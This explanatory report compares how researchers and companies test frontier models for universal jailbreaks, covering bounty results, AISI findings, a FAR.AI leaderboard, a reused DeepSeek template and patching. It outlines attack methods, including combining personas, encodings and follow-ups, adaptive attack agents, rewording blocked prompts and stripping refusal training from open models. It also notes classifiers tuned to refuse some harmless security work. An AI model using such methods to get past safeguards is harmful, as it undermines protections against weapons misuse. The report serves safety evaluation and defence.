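*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs in bounty programmes with eight questions each. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight |
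|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, which also uses the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version did best, but it also faced the fewest attempts. At the first design's success rate, 198,000 attempts would produce, on average, about 1.1 jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions. If successes are independent, the chance of seeing none would still be about 32%. The zero in the last row is therefore weak evidence that the production version is harder to jailbreak universally than the first design. The questions and rewards also changed between programmes.

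The third design shows more directly that such tests can miss a universal jailbreak. No participant in the bounty programme found one for this design, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The reduction in wrongly refused requests is much clearer. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the production version flagged only 0.05% of queries. Anthropic can therefore run it on a commercial service, which would have been impractical with the 2025 prototype.

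### Bounties and system cards

OpenAI's bounty programmes offer separate rewards for a single prompt that works on every question and for several prompts that together cover them all. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten biology and chemistry questions, each in a new conversation, without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts could earn $10,000.

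OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) still required a single prompt but reduced the number of questions to five. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the top reward to $50,000. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement gives no results, including whether anyone had won before.

OpenAI's definition is stricter than Anthropic's about form, because the same prompt has to work every time. But a short list of questions can't establish a high success rate. If the questions are a random sample, these are the lowest true success rates compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence:

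| Questions, all answered | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 10 | 74% |

Even these figures overstate how widely a jailbreak works when participants know the questions in advance, as they did in Anthropic's tests, and nobody tries the jailbreak on held-out questions.

Anthropic set up a programme for security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. The company had said in June 2026 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but it expects someone eventually will. It believes every safeguard in the industry is already vulnerable to narrower ones. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes without an agreed test.

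It is harder to judge whether a jailbreak of Fable 5 has succeeded, because a different model may have written the answer. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, Fable 5 hands a conversation over to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 when its classifiers detect cyber use. An answer to a suspicious request therefore doesn't prove that someone has jailbroken Fable 5.

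Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes Fable and Mythos as one model with two levels of safeguards. Tests of Fable's safeguards therefore apply to that product, not to the underlying model.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. In its best-known comparison, which tested two models released six months apart on biological misuse, an expert needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than seven hours for the second.

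The expert took roughly 40 times as long in the second test because it required developing a new jailbreak, whereas in the first test the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public. That easier method no longer worked on the second model, but a comparison of two models can't establish a trend for the whole industry. The expert also has to spend the seven hours only once, because the finished jailbreak works on many requests until the company blocks it.

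AISI found that some recent models were vulnerable to basic public jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Even on the same model, jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biological misuse, partly because companies build some of their monitoring only for that subject. Within a single subject, some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. How widely a jailbreak works on biological requests may therefore differ from how widely it works on everything a model should refuse.

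More capable models weren't necessarily safer. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, AISI found that scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into their defences.

AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement about Fable 5. But AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak every time, which is a reason for caution about any test that finds none.

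### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues ran the broadest public comparison of commercial models in July 2026. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Each jailbreak combined one core strategy with optional additions, such as a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

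The first round tried each combination on eight requests in each area of misuse. Those that worked on at least half of an area's requests were tried on 24 new ones and, if they passed again, on all 72. The cut-off in the final round was 75%. That round reused the 32 requests from the first two, so it wasn't a completely fresh test. But nobody adjusted the combinations to fit particular requests, which makes this a better test of universality than a bounty with a short, known list of questions.

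| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs assume that an attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the figure for the last two models as an estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists.

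The expert kept reusing the most reliable building blocks, so many of the combinations probably succeed for the same reasons, and the 385 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 don't represent 385 separate weaknesses. Some also encode the request, so they aren't templates in the strict sense. Most of the jailbreaks from the random search qualified in only one area of misuse. The expert's combinations were more likely to qualify in three or more, which is better evidence of broad universality.

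A newer model can be safer in one area but not in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share of all combinations that work could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations, so the random search is consistent with as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A number that large is less likely because the expert also found none.

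The main limitation is that no attack adapted to the target model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, although they say such methods can work better against the strongest defences. Ma and colleagues' agent, which adapts its attacks to each request, succeeded on all 50 of their requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. The two studies used different requests and judges, but together they suggest that a model can resist a large collection of reusable jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to attacks adapted to each request.

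### An old prompt on a new model

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found much weaker safeguards on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model. On DeepSeek's own online service, the model refused every harmful request sent without a jailbreak. They then reused, unchanged, a jailbreak prompt shared on social media for an earlier version, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on 100% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

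This is the strongest result for a single public template on a recent model, but Struppek and colleagues don't state how many requests they used, so the margin of error is unknown. Two prompts they wrote themselves each reached 99.6%, and the slower of the two took about two and a half hours to develop.

The contrast with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for differences between the tests to explain. In 2026, one universal template can still get past a capable model's refusal training, at least when the company hasn't added strong safeguards around the model.

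### Whether jailbroken answers are accurate

A jailbreak that gets an answer to every question is of limited use if many of the answers are wrong. Instructions for a weapon are difficult to check safely, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then tried eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions. All the jailbreaks they tested got the models to answer mathematics questions, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. They call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax.

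Evidence from stronger models is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA questions under two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. Accuracy was 74.2% without an attack, 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. Each question has four options, so the last figure is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding under the jailbreaks Struppek and colleagues tried. AISI's jailbreaks also produced answers almost as accurate as those of similar models without safeguards. Timm and colleagues cite *Jailbroken frontier models retain their capabilities* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the jailbreak tax disappears as models become more capable.

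These results are consistent if the jailbreak tax depends on the jailbreak as well as the model. Disguising a question and its answer gives the model extra work, which a readable template avoids by leaving the question unchanged. Strong classifiers may therefore make a jailbreak less useful even when they don't stop it, by forcing attackers to use methods that distort the question and answer more. Cunningham and colleagues warn against relying on this, because the large gap between their two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

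Accuracy matters most in a task with many steps. A template that gets an answer 95% of the time has a 60% chance of getting ten answers in a row. If only 70% of those answers are correct, the chance that it gets ten correct ones is 1.7%. Timm and colleagues didn't check accuracy, so their counts measure how often models comply, not how much an attacker would gain.

### Recognising and patching reused text

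A company can train its model or classifiers to block a template that many people reuse, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-3.5 in 2023. Prompts found by searching separately for each request share less wording, so blocking one may do little to stop the next.

*Rapid Response* (2024) studies how well a company can block new jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Its most successful method, guard fine-tuning, trains a separate screening model on those examples and on variations that a language model generates from them. In the paper's benchmark, this substantially reduced the attack success rate of both the example jailbreaks and other jailbreaks, while refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly. The generated variations were important for blocking jailbreaks that were not among the examples.

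In response to the jailbreak behind the June 2026 government order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists new ones.

Attackers can also reword a blocked template. Small wording changes made some of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested in 2023 work again. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked widely shared prompts, so they usually wrote new versions based on the same ideas. Their results on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that many familiar ideas still work on some commercial models when reworded.

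A company also has to discover a jailbreak before blocking it. Someone with a private template that works on ten questions may need only ten queries, which leaves the company little time to respond. Patching probably works best against people who rely on widely shared templates.

Broader blocking affects more legitimate users. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse some harmless security work, giving them what it calls a larger "safety margin" than on earlier models. Anthropic's severity scale also allows a higher rating for jailbreaks that the company can't fix soon.

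Developers can't patch copies of open models that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek could block the old prompt on its own service or in a later release, but anyone with a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro can keep using the prompt on it. AISI adds that people who run an open model themselves can switch off any separate monitoring and cheaply remove the model's refusal training, so that they no longer need a jailbreak.

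### Disclosure

Timm and colleagues left details of successful jailbreaks out of their public report to avoid enabling misuse. They gave the AI companies a full version before publication, and governments and established security researchers can request it. FAR.AI's general policy is to report weaknesses to developers who can fix them, and to tell the wider community about those that nobody can fix so that it can prepare.

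OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, answers and findings, so participants can't even publish that they failed. This helps keep attackers from getting working jailbreaks, but it also prevents outsiders from trying a winning prompt on new requests to measure how universal it is.
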